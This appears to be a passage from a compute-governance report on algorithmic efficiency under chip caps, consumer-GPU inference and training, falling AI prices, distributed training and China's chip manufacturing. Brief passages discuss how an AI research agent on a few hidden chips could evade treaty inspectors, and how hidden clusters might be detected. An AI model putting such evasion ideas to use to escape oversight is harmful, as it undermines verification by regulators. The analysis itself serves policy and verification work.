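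Chip controls on a single country differ from a worldwide cap because developers elsewhere keep publishing methods and training models that restricted developers can distill. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Companies in that position can try to make up the difference with distillation and skilled staff. DeepSeek-V3 shows how much compute a restricted developer can sometimes save. It took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which are slower than H100s, while Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on H100s and performed about the same or worse, according to Sanderson and colleagues. This is weak evidence about efficiency under a worldwide cap, because DeepSeek could draw on research from laboratories with far more chips.

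### AI systems as researchers

AI systems that do research could raise r even if the number of chips never grew. The labour they add would matter a great deal if progress is limited by ideas, but hardly at all if it is limited by experiments. Sanderson and colleagues expect automated search to be especially good at finding improvements that work at any scale, because it can test them in small models using little compute.

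Some treaty drafts ban algorithmic research, but AI agents that can do this research would make the ban harder to enforce. Inspectors could monitor human researchers by watching who employs them and what they publish. An AI agent running on a few hidden chips would leave neither kind of evidence. The law could still punish the person who started it, but inspectors would first have to find the chips. A training-compute threshold wouldn't help either, since it doesn't restrict running a model that already exists.

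So far, agents working alone have added little in the speedrun. METR had six models start from a record set in March 2026 and gave each five days and up to $10,000 for computing and model use. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training about 1% and 1.5% faster, equal to one or two human contributions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, though he described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

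The agents also used far more computing power than people do. Each had 32 H100s, twice the treaty's exemption of 16, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost in most runs. METR attributes part of this to an inefficient set-up. If agents keep needing so many experiments, they will help a developer with 16 chips much less than they help a large laboratory.

People working with AI may gain more than agents working alone. Four speedrun records up to April 2026 credit an AI agent alongside a person. In one, the agent discovered that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR rated the ideas in all four as shallow to moderate, but found them similar to recent human contributions. Anthropic staff now merge eight times as much code per day as they did before they had AI. Thomas Kwa of METR argues from this that Anthropic's researchers are plausibly more than twice as productive,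 though his estimate depends on economic assumptions about how code turns into research results.

Faster research on that scale isn't yet visible in overall progress. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score on its capabilities index had risen linearly since September 2024, at 14 points a year. That was faster than the 6 points a year for models without reasoning, but the rate did not increase further as AI systems took on more research work. The index lags research, because a gain affects it only once a developer releases the improved model. It also reflects both compute growth and better methods, so a change in one could hide a change in the other.

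Automated research could sustain itself on fixed hardware if doubling research effort at least doubled efficiency, because each round of progress would then be enough to drive the next. Under the values that Whitfill and colleagues use for OpenAI, doubling labour alone eventually raises efficiency by only about 1.55×, so progress would die down. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, thinks earlier estimates of these returns were too low in one respect, because they took progress to be 3× a year, and too high in another, because they ignored gains that came from scaling up. He expects compute to be a strong bottleneck but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold gain in one year.

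### A range for r under restriction

Nobody has measured r under a cap, so the ranges below are inferences from the evidence in this section and the previous two. They depend on what the rules restrict.

| Restriction | Inferred yearly fall in compute | Years to close a 500-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls on one country while others keep scaling | 3× to 20× | 5.7 to 2.1 |
| Worldwide ceiling on training runs, with chips still plentiful | 2× to 6× | 9.0 to 3.5 |
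| Worldwide freeze on the number of AI chips as well | 1.3× to 4×, most likely about 2× | 24 to 4.5, most likely about 9 |

If only one country is restricted, there is little reason to expect its efficiency to improve more slowly than the usual estimates of catch-up progress, because its developers can still copy work done elsewhere. The upper end is the 20× a year that Scher of MIRI expected without restrictions. A worldwide ceiling on training runs would end the supply of stronger models to copy from, but researchers could still run unlimited small experiments. The *Rosetta Stone* study's main estimate is 6× a year, which probably includes some gains from copying.

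Under a freeze on chips, the most likely rate of efficiency improvement is estimated from small-scale work on modest hardware. In *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, Gundlach estimates progress at GPT-2's scale at 1.6× a year with the data held fixed and about 2.2× with better data included. Speedrun contestants have recently achieved about 2× a year. The low end of 1.3× is close to the speedrun's rate from new techniques alone, and to the rate in the model with researchers when compute stops growing. The rate could fall further over decades if ideas get harder to find. The high end of 4× allows for better reasoning training and for AI systems that greatly increase the supply of research labour. In the same model, research labour would have to grow about ninefold every year to reach 4×. Self-sustaining automated research would push r above all of these ranges.

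## Prices and consumer hardware

The estimates so far cover what skilled developers can do with a given amount of compute, while market data show what ordinary buyers can get. Gaming graphics cards matter most here because shops sell them freely and the 2022 US export controls exempted them. One card can run a model that would have been among the best in the world about a year earlier, but training such a model on one card would take centuries.

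### Running a model on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models that fit on a single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. The card then cost under $2,500. Epoch estimated the lag by fitting one trend line to the scores of the best models that fit on the card and another to the scores of frontier models, then measuring the average time between the lines.

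| Measure | What it tests | Average lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A mix of tests | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge and reasoning | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 7.4 months |
| LMArena | Which of two answers people prefer | 12.4 months |

The first three agree partly because the index includes the other two tests. Individual models fit the pattern. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA Diamond in July 2025, close to the 75% that OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

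Memory determines which models a card can run. When compressed to about 4 bits, each parameter takes up 0.54 bytes on average. Epoch adds 6.6 GiB (a GiB is about a billion bytes) for the model's record of the text so far, assuming 8,000 tokens, and 2 GiB for other software. The RTX 5090 has 29.8 GiB, enough for a model of about 40 billion parameters. Reasoning models can write 20,000 tokens for one answer, which increases the record to 15 GiB and lowers the limit to about 25 billion parameters.

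Epoch warns that developers of small open models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. Epoch also took its scores from published tests and did not run the compressed models on a graphics card, so a buyer might get slightly worse results.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work up to late October 2026, includes no newer measurement for gaming cards, but Epoch AI's capabilities index allows a rough update. Qwen 3.5 Flash, the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model from February 2026, scores 144.9. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025 (142.0) and o3 from April 2025 (147.3), which puts the small model 10 to 12 months behind. The error range on its score is 141 to 151, so this comparison is not evidence that the lag has grown, but it suggests that "within a year" still holds.

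These models are fast enough for everyday use. The technology blog Intelligibberish (2026) lists the next version, Qwen 3.6 35B, at 100 to 120 tokens a second (faster than anyone reads) on an RTX 4090, the previous generation's top card.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The most capable open-weight models are too big for one gaming card, so their users rent data-centre chips or buy several cards. Between January and late May 2026, these models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch measured the gap for each day by finding the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

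"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Epoch re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the repetitions. If the open-weight model must instead have a higher central estimate, the lag lengthens to six months. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

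Both 2026 figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for public ones. The leading closed laboratories also hold back some of their best models, so these don't count towards the frontier. On cybersecurity tests, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Open-weight models can still do serious work despite a lag of several months. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Epoch AI also reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

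If these trends continue, a capability that first appears in a closed model will be available in a downloadable model four to seven months later, and a gaming card will be able to run it after about a year. A limit on training can only stop developers from producing new models, and the leading open-weight models take a lot of compute to train. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly six times the draft treaty's ceiling. Under that ceiling, better open-weight models would appear much more slowly or not at all.

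### Training a model on one gaming card

Nvidia rates the RTX 5090 at 2.095 × 10^14 FLOP/s for 16-bit arithmetic of the kind used in training, about a fifth of the speed of an H100. An owner who ran it for a year at 40% of that peak would get

(2.095 × 10^14 FLOP/s) × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 s) ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP

| Training compute | Time on one RTX 5090 | Cards needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
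| 10^21 FLOP, roughly GPT-2 | 4.5 months | 1 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.8 years | 4 |
| 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, gpt-oss-20b | 210 years | 210 |
| 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling | 380 years | 380 |

The last column assumes that the cards lose no time exchanging data, which is optimistic. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the times.

The third row shows how much more compute it takes to train a model than to run it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b fits easily on a gaming card, but one card would need two centuries to train it. Producing a token takes about 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses, and gpt-oss-20b uses 3.6 billion at a time, so each token takes about 7 × 10^9 FLOP. Training the model took as much arithmetic as generating 76 trillion tokens. Anyone who downloads the model can run it without repeating that training.

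Memory also limits training on consumer cards. The usual training method stores about 16 bytes for each parameter, including a record of its recent adjustments, while running a compressed model takes half a byte per parameter. A card that can run a model with 40 billion parameters can therefore train one with only about 2 billion in the usual way. Fine-tuning a model that someone else has trained is easier, because it takes far less compute and can leave most of the parameters unchanged.

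A single card is therefore a small threat to a training limit for now. If a dangerous capability initially takes 10^26 FLOP, the owner of one RTX 5090 would wait 9.6 years at 3× a year, 4.6 years at 10× and 2.6 years at 60×, by the formula used for the 16-chip cluster. Those waits are about 1.7 times as long as for the owner of 16 H100s. It takes about 76 RTX 5090s to match the rated speed of 16 H100s.

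### Cheaper chips, until 2026

Price-performance has improved steadily over the long run. Tadepalli uses a rate of about 1.3× a year, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses about 1.5×. At those rates, price-performance doubles every 2.6 or 1.7 years, and a fixed budget buys 3.7 to 7.6 times as much speed after five years.

Gaming-card prices rose in 2026. By June a new RTX 5090 cost $3,800 or more, according to The AI Bench, a buyer's guide. Used RTX 4090s averaged about $2,374 on eBay because the shortage of newer cards had pushed buyers towards the older model. An RTX 5090 had cost under $2,500 ten months earlier, so its price had risen by at least half. A dollar therefore bought about a third less speed, whereas the 1.3× trend would have given about a quarter more.

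Scarce memory contributed to the higher costs. Data-centre chips and gaming cards both need large amounts of fast memory, and the AI boom has increased demand for it. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) builds its scenarios around the shortage. It measures the cost of running models in dollars per petabyte of data moved, which suits the task because a chip must read a model's parameters from memory repeatedly to generate text. By that measure, expensive memory is a particular problem for people who want to run models.

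The price rise would prolong a limit on compute only briefly. Someone with a fixed budget who pays 52% more per card gets about a third less compute. Algorithms would make up for that in four and a half months if they improve 3× a year, or about two months at 10×. People who already own cards are unaffected. The shortage could also end as manufacturers add capacity, so it gives little reason to expect chips to stay expensive.

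### What it costs to use a model

Many people who use AI never buy a chip. They pay a company per token, and the prices are public, so researchers can follow them more easily than training compute. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model used on a test. This gave the cost of running the whole test, which they related to the score and the date:

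log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score, rescaled) + β₂ × (time)

The coefficient β₂ measures how quickly the price of reaching a fixed score changes. The analysis focuses on models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For these models, the price fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on tests of science, mathematics and software engineering. The software result is the least certain because it uses only 19 models. Across all models, the price fell nearly half as fast.

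As with training compute, how fast prices fell depended heavily on the level of performance. The price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7.

To estimate how much of the fall in prices came from better methods, Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. They divided the price decline for these models by the improvement in hardware, which left about 3× a year. Tadepalli gives the figure for the science test as 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. This is the yearly reduction in the computation needed to run a model with a given score, and it includes gains from better data and distillation.

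Other estimates suggest that the lowest price of reaching a fixed test score falls at a similar or faster rate. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* suggests a fall of very roughly 5× to 10× a year. *From AGI to ASI* reports that Emberson and Roodman found an average fall of 13× a year since 2023 on reasoning, mathematics and science tests.

#### A slower measure

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall because it covers the whole market rather than only the cheapest model. It uses 21,024 posted prices to estimate how the price per token changed at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40%, or a factor of 1.7, per year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%.

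Existing models hardly got cheaper in that time. Almost all of the fall came from new models that were more capable than their predecessors at similar prices. Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The estimated rate also depends on the choice of tests. When Zhu removed six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but under one method the yearly fall slowed from 59% to 32%.

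Price per token can also be misleading because models use very different numbers of tokens to do the same work. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Epoch AI estimates that the total cost fell only about threefold, so the price per token must have nearly tripled. A threefold drop over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold drop per year.

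For an ordinary buyer, the price of a completed task is more useful, but Zhu could not establish whether it had fallen. His three estimates, which all end in July 2026, differ even in direction:

| Start of the series | Central estimate of the yearly change in price per task |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 36% rise |
| September 2025 | 120% rise |
| March 2026 | 38% fall |

The three series also use different methods, and all of their 95% intervals are consistent with no change. The main problem is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. He has withdrawn the per-task result from an earlier version of the paper. His data also cover only 14 of the 87 models behind Emberson and Roodman's 13× estimate, so they neither confirm nor contradict it.

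Annual rates calculated from very short periods can be absurd. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026), the lowest average cost of a robot's subtask fell from $2.36 to $0.38 in 55 days. At that rate, the cost would fall more than 100,000-fold in a year.

### Why prices say little about training compute

The price of a capability depends on many things besides training compute, including the seller's profit margin, so the fall of 5× to 10× a year that Gundlach and colleagues found in prices does not show that training requirements are falling at the same rate. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80% as competition forced laboratories to lower prices. That fivefold cut equals a full year's fall at the lower end of the range, but it did not change the amount of compute used to train the model.

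Developers can also spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. A company with millions of users would often prefer a smaller model trained on much more data, because each answer then costs less. Recent open-weight models used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla study recommends, and the ratio has grown 3.1× a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

Training a smaller model on more data can greatly reduce the price of using it. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so a developer who keeps compute constant but uses 20 times as much data per parameter gets a model that is √20, or about 4.5, times smaller and costs about 4.5 times less to run. The smaller model would be slightly less capable. Making up the difference would take extra training compute, so the price of using a model with the original capability would fall while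 the compute needed to train it rose.

The price of a small distilled model also leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. Reasoning instead raises the price, because longer answers cost more to produce. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the best models on these tests rose 3× to 18× a year, even as the price of reaching any fixed score fell.

The 3× that remains after removing the effects of hardware and competition is close to the 2.7× a year that Ho and colleagues found for training. This is somewhat reassuring, but the two figures measure different quantities and could match by coincidence. Prices are much better evidence about who can use an existing capability. *From AGI to ASI* calculates that if the compute cost of running a model falls 4× a year, work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years.

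### Training across scattered clusters

A few gaming cards can't train a large model, but millions of these cards exist, so it matters whether people can combine them. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, so developers usually put them in one building with very fast connections. Researchers have found ways to exchange results less often and in compressed form, and groups have used these methods to train models over the ordinary internet.

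Prime Intellect published an early large example of distributed training in November 2024. INTELLECT-1 has 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s across three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, by the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token. The largest published run of this kind by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters and about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and more than twice what 16 H100s can supply in a year, but only about a thousandth of the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4.

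Both projects used data-centre chips, with several in each location. They are good evidence that small professional clusters can work together, but much weaker evidence that gaming cards in people's homes can, because a home card has less memory and usually a slower internet connection. On rated speed alone, 180 RTX 5090s running for a year could match the compute used to train Covenant-72B, but no published training run of that size has used gaming cards.

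A regulator who counts only data-centre chips is assuming that training AI models on networks of consumer cards will remain difficult. If it became practical, the amount of relevant hardware would be much larger than the official count. A million cards as fast as the RTX 5090 would perform 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40% of their peak speed, about five times the estimated training compute for Grok 4. A real network would achieve much less, because cards would wait for one another and owners would switch them off. Even 1% of that total would be 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 took.

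Whether a rule covers consumer hardware also depends on how it defines a chip. A limit on total computing speed, like the draft treaty's, can cover a room of 76 gaming cards as well as a rack of 16 H100s. A rule that names particular data-centre products leaves out gaming cards and would need revising if developers began to train large models on them.

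## Chip factories, older process nodes and the spread of manufacturing skill

Chip controls work only while the countries they target can't make advanced chips themselves. China already makes AI chips in large numbers, but it relies on older machines and doesn't have enough of the right memory. Huawei, its leading designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. How long that gap lasts depends mostly on whether and how soon China learns to build the chipmaking machines it lacks.

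### How an AI chip is made

A chip factory, or fab, builds circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, a lithography machine uses light to copy a pattern from a mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The fab then etches away or adds material according to that pattern. The finished wafer holds dozens of identical rectangles, or dies, which the fab cuts apart.

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the arithmetic, with memory dies, which store the data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies with thousands of tiny wires running to the logic. In the last stage, packaging, the manufacturer mounts logic and HBM side by side on an interposer, usually a slice of silicon that carries the wiring. A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 mm², according to Epoch AI, so designers put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell joins two large logic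 dies to eight stacks of HBM.

Some dies on every wafer have defects. If defects fall at random with density D, the yield, or share of dies of area A that work, is roughly

yield = e^(−D × A)

Large dies are expensive to make on an immature process. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, had two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². If 30% of the larger dies worked, 48% of the smaller ones would work when made in the same factory.

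A handful of suppliers dominate both high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced lithography, as Barnett notes. The tightest bottleneck is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Each machine has more than 100,000 components and costs $200 million to $300 million, and ASML makes only about 70 a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Why China’s EUV ambitions are unlikely this decade*. The company relies on 5,100 suppliers, including Carl Zeiss for optics and Trumpf for lasers. No EUV machine has reached China, because the United States persuaded the Netherlands to block a sale in 2019 and export controls have prevented any sales since.

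### Printing fine lines with older machines

EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, which lets them print finer details than the previous generation, immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines. DUV machines focus 193-nanometre light through a layer of very pure water, and they can't print the smallest features of a 7-nanometre chip in a single exposure.

Fabs get around this with multipatterning. In one version, the machine prints a row of parallel ridges. The fab coats the sides of each ridge with a thin film, then removes the ridge, leaving two walls of film. This doubles the number of lines and halves their spacing. Repeating the process halves the spacing again. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) infer from microscope images that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, starts with ridges 128 nanometres apart and ends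 with lines 32 nanometres apart.

Each extra step takes time and can misalign the pattern, which lowers yield. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* reports that JP Morgan analysts estimate SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's best chips. A long cycle delays the first chips from a new design, but it doesn't by itself reduce yearly output once the production line is full.

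### What teardowns show about SMIC

The best evidence of what SMIC can make comes from analysts who buy a phone, cut open its processor and measure the circuits. SMIC was shipping its first 7-nanometre-class chips by 2022. In 2023 Huawei used SMIC's next process, N+2, for a phone processor. *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* (heise online) mentions claims that N+2 is a close copy of TSMC's process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a later process, N+3, in Huawei's Kirin 9030 and judged it "significantly less scaled" than the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

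Ahmad and Wagner of the research firm SemiAnalysis measured N+3 in detail in June 2026 and projected how far SMIC could advance without EUV. The figure for TSMC's N3P, the process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, comes from Epoch AI.

| Process | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | 108 | Measured |
| SMIC N+3 | 113 | Measured |
| SMIC N+4 | 138 | Projected |
| SMIC N+5 | 164 | Projected |
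| TSMC N3P | 224 | Reported |

SMIC has matched an older TSMC process, but its process has half the transistor density of the one Nvidia now uses. It is further behind in energy efficiency. Apple's low-power processor core does 20% more work than Huawei's fastest core and draws 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it does more than five times as much work per unit of energy. Some of that gap comes from Apple's better design, so the older process accounts for only part of it.

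A teardown can't reveal the yield, the cost or how many chips the factory made, and it gives little evidence of whether a country could have made the chip unaided. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* points out that SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips with DUV machines it had stockpiled from ASML. A teardown of the Ascend 910C found logic dies from TSMC and memory from South Korea, so Huawei's early output was a poor guide to what China could produce once the foreign parts ran out.

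Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It promises density equivalent to a 1.4-nanometre process within five years, but gave no independent performance data, according to TechCentral's *Huawei claims chip design breakthrough*. Ahmad and Wagner explain that Huawei counts the transistors in every layer of the stack. By that method, its roadmap reaches 295 million transistors per mm² in 2031, but a chip from the American company AMD would reach 460 million in 2026. Epoch AI expects the first Ascend chip with stacked logic in 2030, two years after Nvidia's first such chip.

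### How many AI chips Huawei can make

Estimates of SMIC's capacity conflict. SemiAnalysis put its output at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called its estimate conservative. In February 2026 Nikkei Asia put the current figure for all of China at only about 20,000, with plans for 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026), a Russian summary of that report, adds a rumour, which deserves little weight, that SMIC's 7-nanometre yield is just 30%.

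Even the pessimistic numbers leave plenty of capacity for logic dies. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². At a 30% yield, 43 of them work, enough for 21 Ascend 950s. Making 1.5 million such chips in a year would take about 6,000 wafers a month, less than a third of the lower capacity estimate. (This leaves out packaging losses and the larger dies of older Ascend models.)

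Memory is the real limit. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output by adding up the memory it can get.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Likely source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower Chinese memory, not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled in 2024, plus HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

The total of 1.5 million chips matches what Huawei expects to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Only 16% of them would use Chinese HBM. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, had just begun to produce HBM in quantity, so Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of inference that needs the least memory bandwidth.

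Epoch converts chips of different speeds into H100-equivalents. By this measure, Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, 26 times as many. At the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty range, Huawei's share reaches 6%. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) alone, its output would stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. By then Nvidia would have 11 times as much usable HBM and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so it would produce about 100 times as much computing power in total.

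Huawei may do somewhat better than this. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027, and CXMT began mass production of a new generation of memory. But a faster design doesn't increase the supply of HBM, and CXMT's new products are a different kind of memory.

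#### A small share is still a lot of computing

The ratio to Nvidia is the right measure for a race between countries, but the absolute amount of compute matters more for a limit on dangerous training. If 880,000 H100-equivalents ran for a year at 40% of their 16-bit peak, they would perform about 10^28 FLOP, some 20 times the estimate for Grok 4. Huawei's customers will use many of the chips to run models rather than train them, and no single developer will get them all, but a tenth of the total would be twice Grok 4's training compute. Chip controls slow China down relative to the United States, but they can't keep its training runs below a threshold of 10^24 or even 10^26 FLOP without its agreement.

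Inspectors would also have to watch any such factory closely. A hidden cluster equal to 1,000 H100s would need about 2,000 Ascend 950s, since each has roughly half an H100's speed in 8-bit arithmetic. At a 30% yield, the logic dies would come from fewer than 100 wafers, which a factory making 20,000 wafers a month produces in a few hours. Tracking high-bandwidth memory and packaging as well would make a diversion harder, because the dies are useless for such a cluster without them.

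### The lithography machines China can't yet replace

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*. China can still buy one model capable of 7-nanometre work. If those imports stopped, SMIC would need domestic machines to expand its most advanced production.

The first Chinese-made immersion lithography machines have only just arrived. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that the Shanghai company Aishengna has delivered five for testing at 28 nanometres. A report by The Information, as quoted in Slashdot's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools*, also gives a figure of five for 2026, rising to about 20 in 2027. It adds that some critical parts still come from Japan. ASML makes 130 comparable machines a year, according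 to James's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). The best Chinese design resembles one that ASML developed in 2008, according to Tom's Hardware.

EUV is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had finished a prototype EUV machine early that year. Jacobs, retelling the story in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, writes that the prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light but has made no working chips. Former ASML engineers helped build it, partly from components salvaged from older machines. The government wants working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic.

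In October 2026, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The same month, a Shanghai startup, Langdao Silex, unveiled a prototype light source and promised to commercialise it within three to five years. The prototype performs far below what a factory needs, Jo (2026) reports in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that China had announced a homegrown DUV machine a few years earlier and that he had yet to hear of a factory using it for mass production.

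#### Forecasts for domestic machines

Making a working chip with a prototype machine is much easier than producing chips at a profit. ASML had early EUV machines by 2006, but chipmakers did not use them commercially until 2019. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, therefore uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines could enter large-scale production.

Its first method uses the time the whole industry took, which was 23 years from the start of a commercial EUV research consortium in 1997 to TSMC's 5-nanometre production in 2020. If China's effort began between 2015 and 2021 and takes as long, it would reach 5-nanometre production between 2038 and 2044. The second method compares China's latest machine, the Shenzhen prototype, with ASML's demonstration machines of 2006 to 2008, which it resembles. Those machines came 12 to 14 years before 5-nanometre production, so China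 would reach that stage between 2037 and 2039.

| Forecast | DUV | EUV |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, industry history | 2032 to 2038, 7 nm production | 2038 to 2044, 5 nm production |
| AI Futures Project, matching machines | 2033 to 2036, 7 nm production | 2037 to 2039, 5 nm production |
| UBS, September 2026 | 2028 to 2031, high-volume immersion machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, March 2026 | By 2030, fully domestic machines | By 2030, pre-commercial |
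| Chinese government target | | 2028, first working chips |

The UBS forecast comes from TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). Much of the disagreement in the table is about definitions, because a DUV machine can enter mass production years before it can make 7-nanometre chips reliably.

China could beat the historical pace. Its engineers know which approaches worked, so they can skip dead ends such as ASML's experiments with xenon as an EUV light source. They also have state funding and stolen or purchased know-how, and increasingly capable AI could help with software and simulation. But ASML could draw on suppliers that were already the best in the world. One missing input can hold up the whole process, and Chinese firms make under 1% of the light-sensitive coatings that China's DUV machines need.

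Only ASML has produced a commercial EUV machine, so the forecasts' ranges are too narrow. ASML's history also makes success look more likely than it was, because Nikon and Canon were established lithography companies too and never produced one. Still, that history is better evidence than a prototype's target date, and it makes large-scale Chinese EUV production before the mid-2030s unlikely.

### What older chips cost in years

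The earlier formula for the delay between two developers with different amounts of compute also gives the delay caused by worse chips. A developer whose chips are a third as efficient is one year behind when progress is 3× a year, about six months behind at 10× and three months behind at 60×. The table applies the formula to several measures of Huawei's disadvantage, using Epoch AI's figures. The per-dollar and per-chip figures compare Huawei's Ascend 950 with Nvidia's B300 in 4-bit arithmetic.

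| Measure | Disadvantage | Delay at 3× | Delay at 10× | Delay at 60× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 2× | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
| Speed per dollar | 3.4× | 13 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Speed per chip | 6.75× | 21 months | 10 months | 6 months |
| Total output in 2026 | 26× | 36 months | 17 months | 10 months |

The speed-per-dollar row uses Epoch's guess that an Ascend 950DT will cost $20,000. All four rows describe 2026, and the gap per chip is widening. Epoch expects it to reach about 17.5× in 2027, which would lengthen the delay at 3× a year from 21 months to 31.

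#### Power, chip count and connections

The rated performance of older chips understates their disadvantage, partly because they use more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia draws 170 megawatts, before cooling, for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, or 2.1 kilowatts each. A real H100 with its share of the server needs about 1.25 kilowatts, based on Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s. The older Ascend chips at the site use about 1.7 times as much power as the H100, Nvidia's 2022 chip, for the same computing capacity, and the gap with Nvidia's current chips is larger. This extra power use would also make a secret cluster of such chips easier to find. The Inner Mongolia site has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of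 AI*.

A developer using slower chips also needs more of them. At the average speed of its own chips, Huawei would have to make about 39 million to match Nvidia's 2026 output, and each would need its own memory and packaging.

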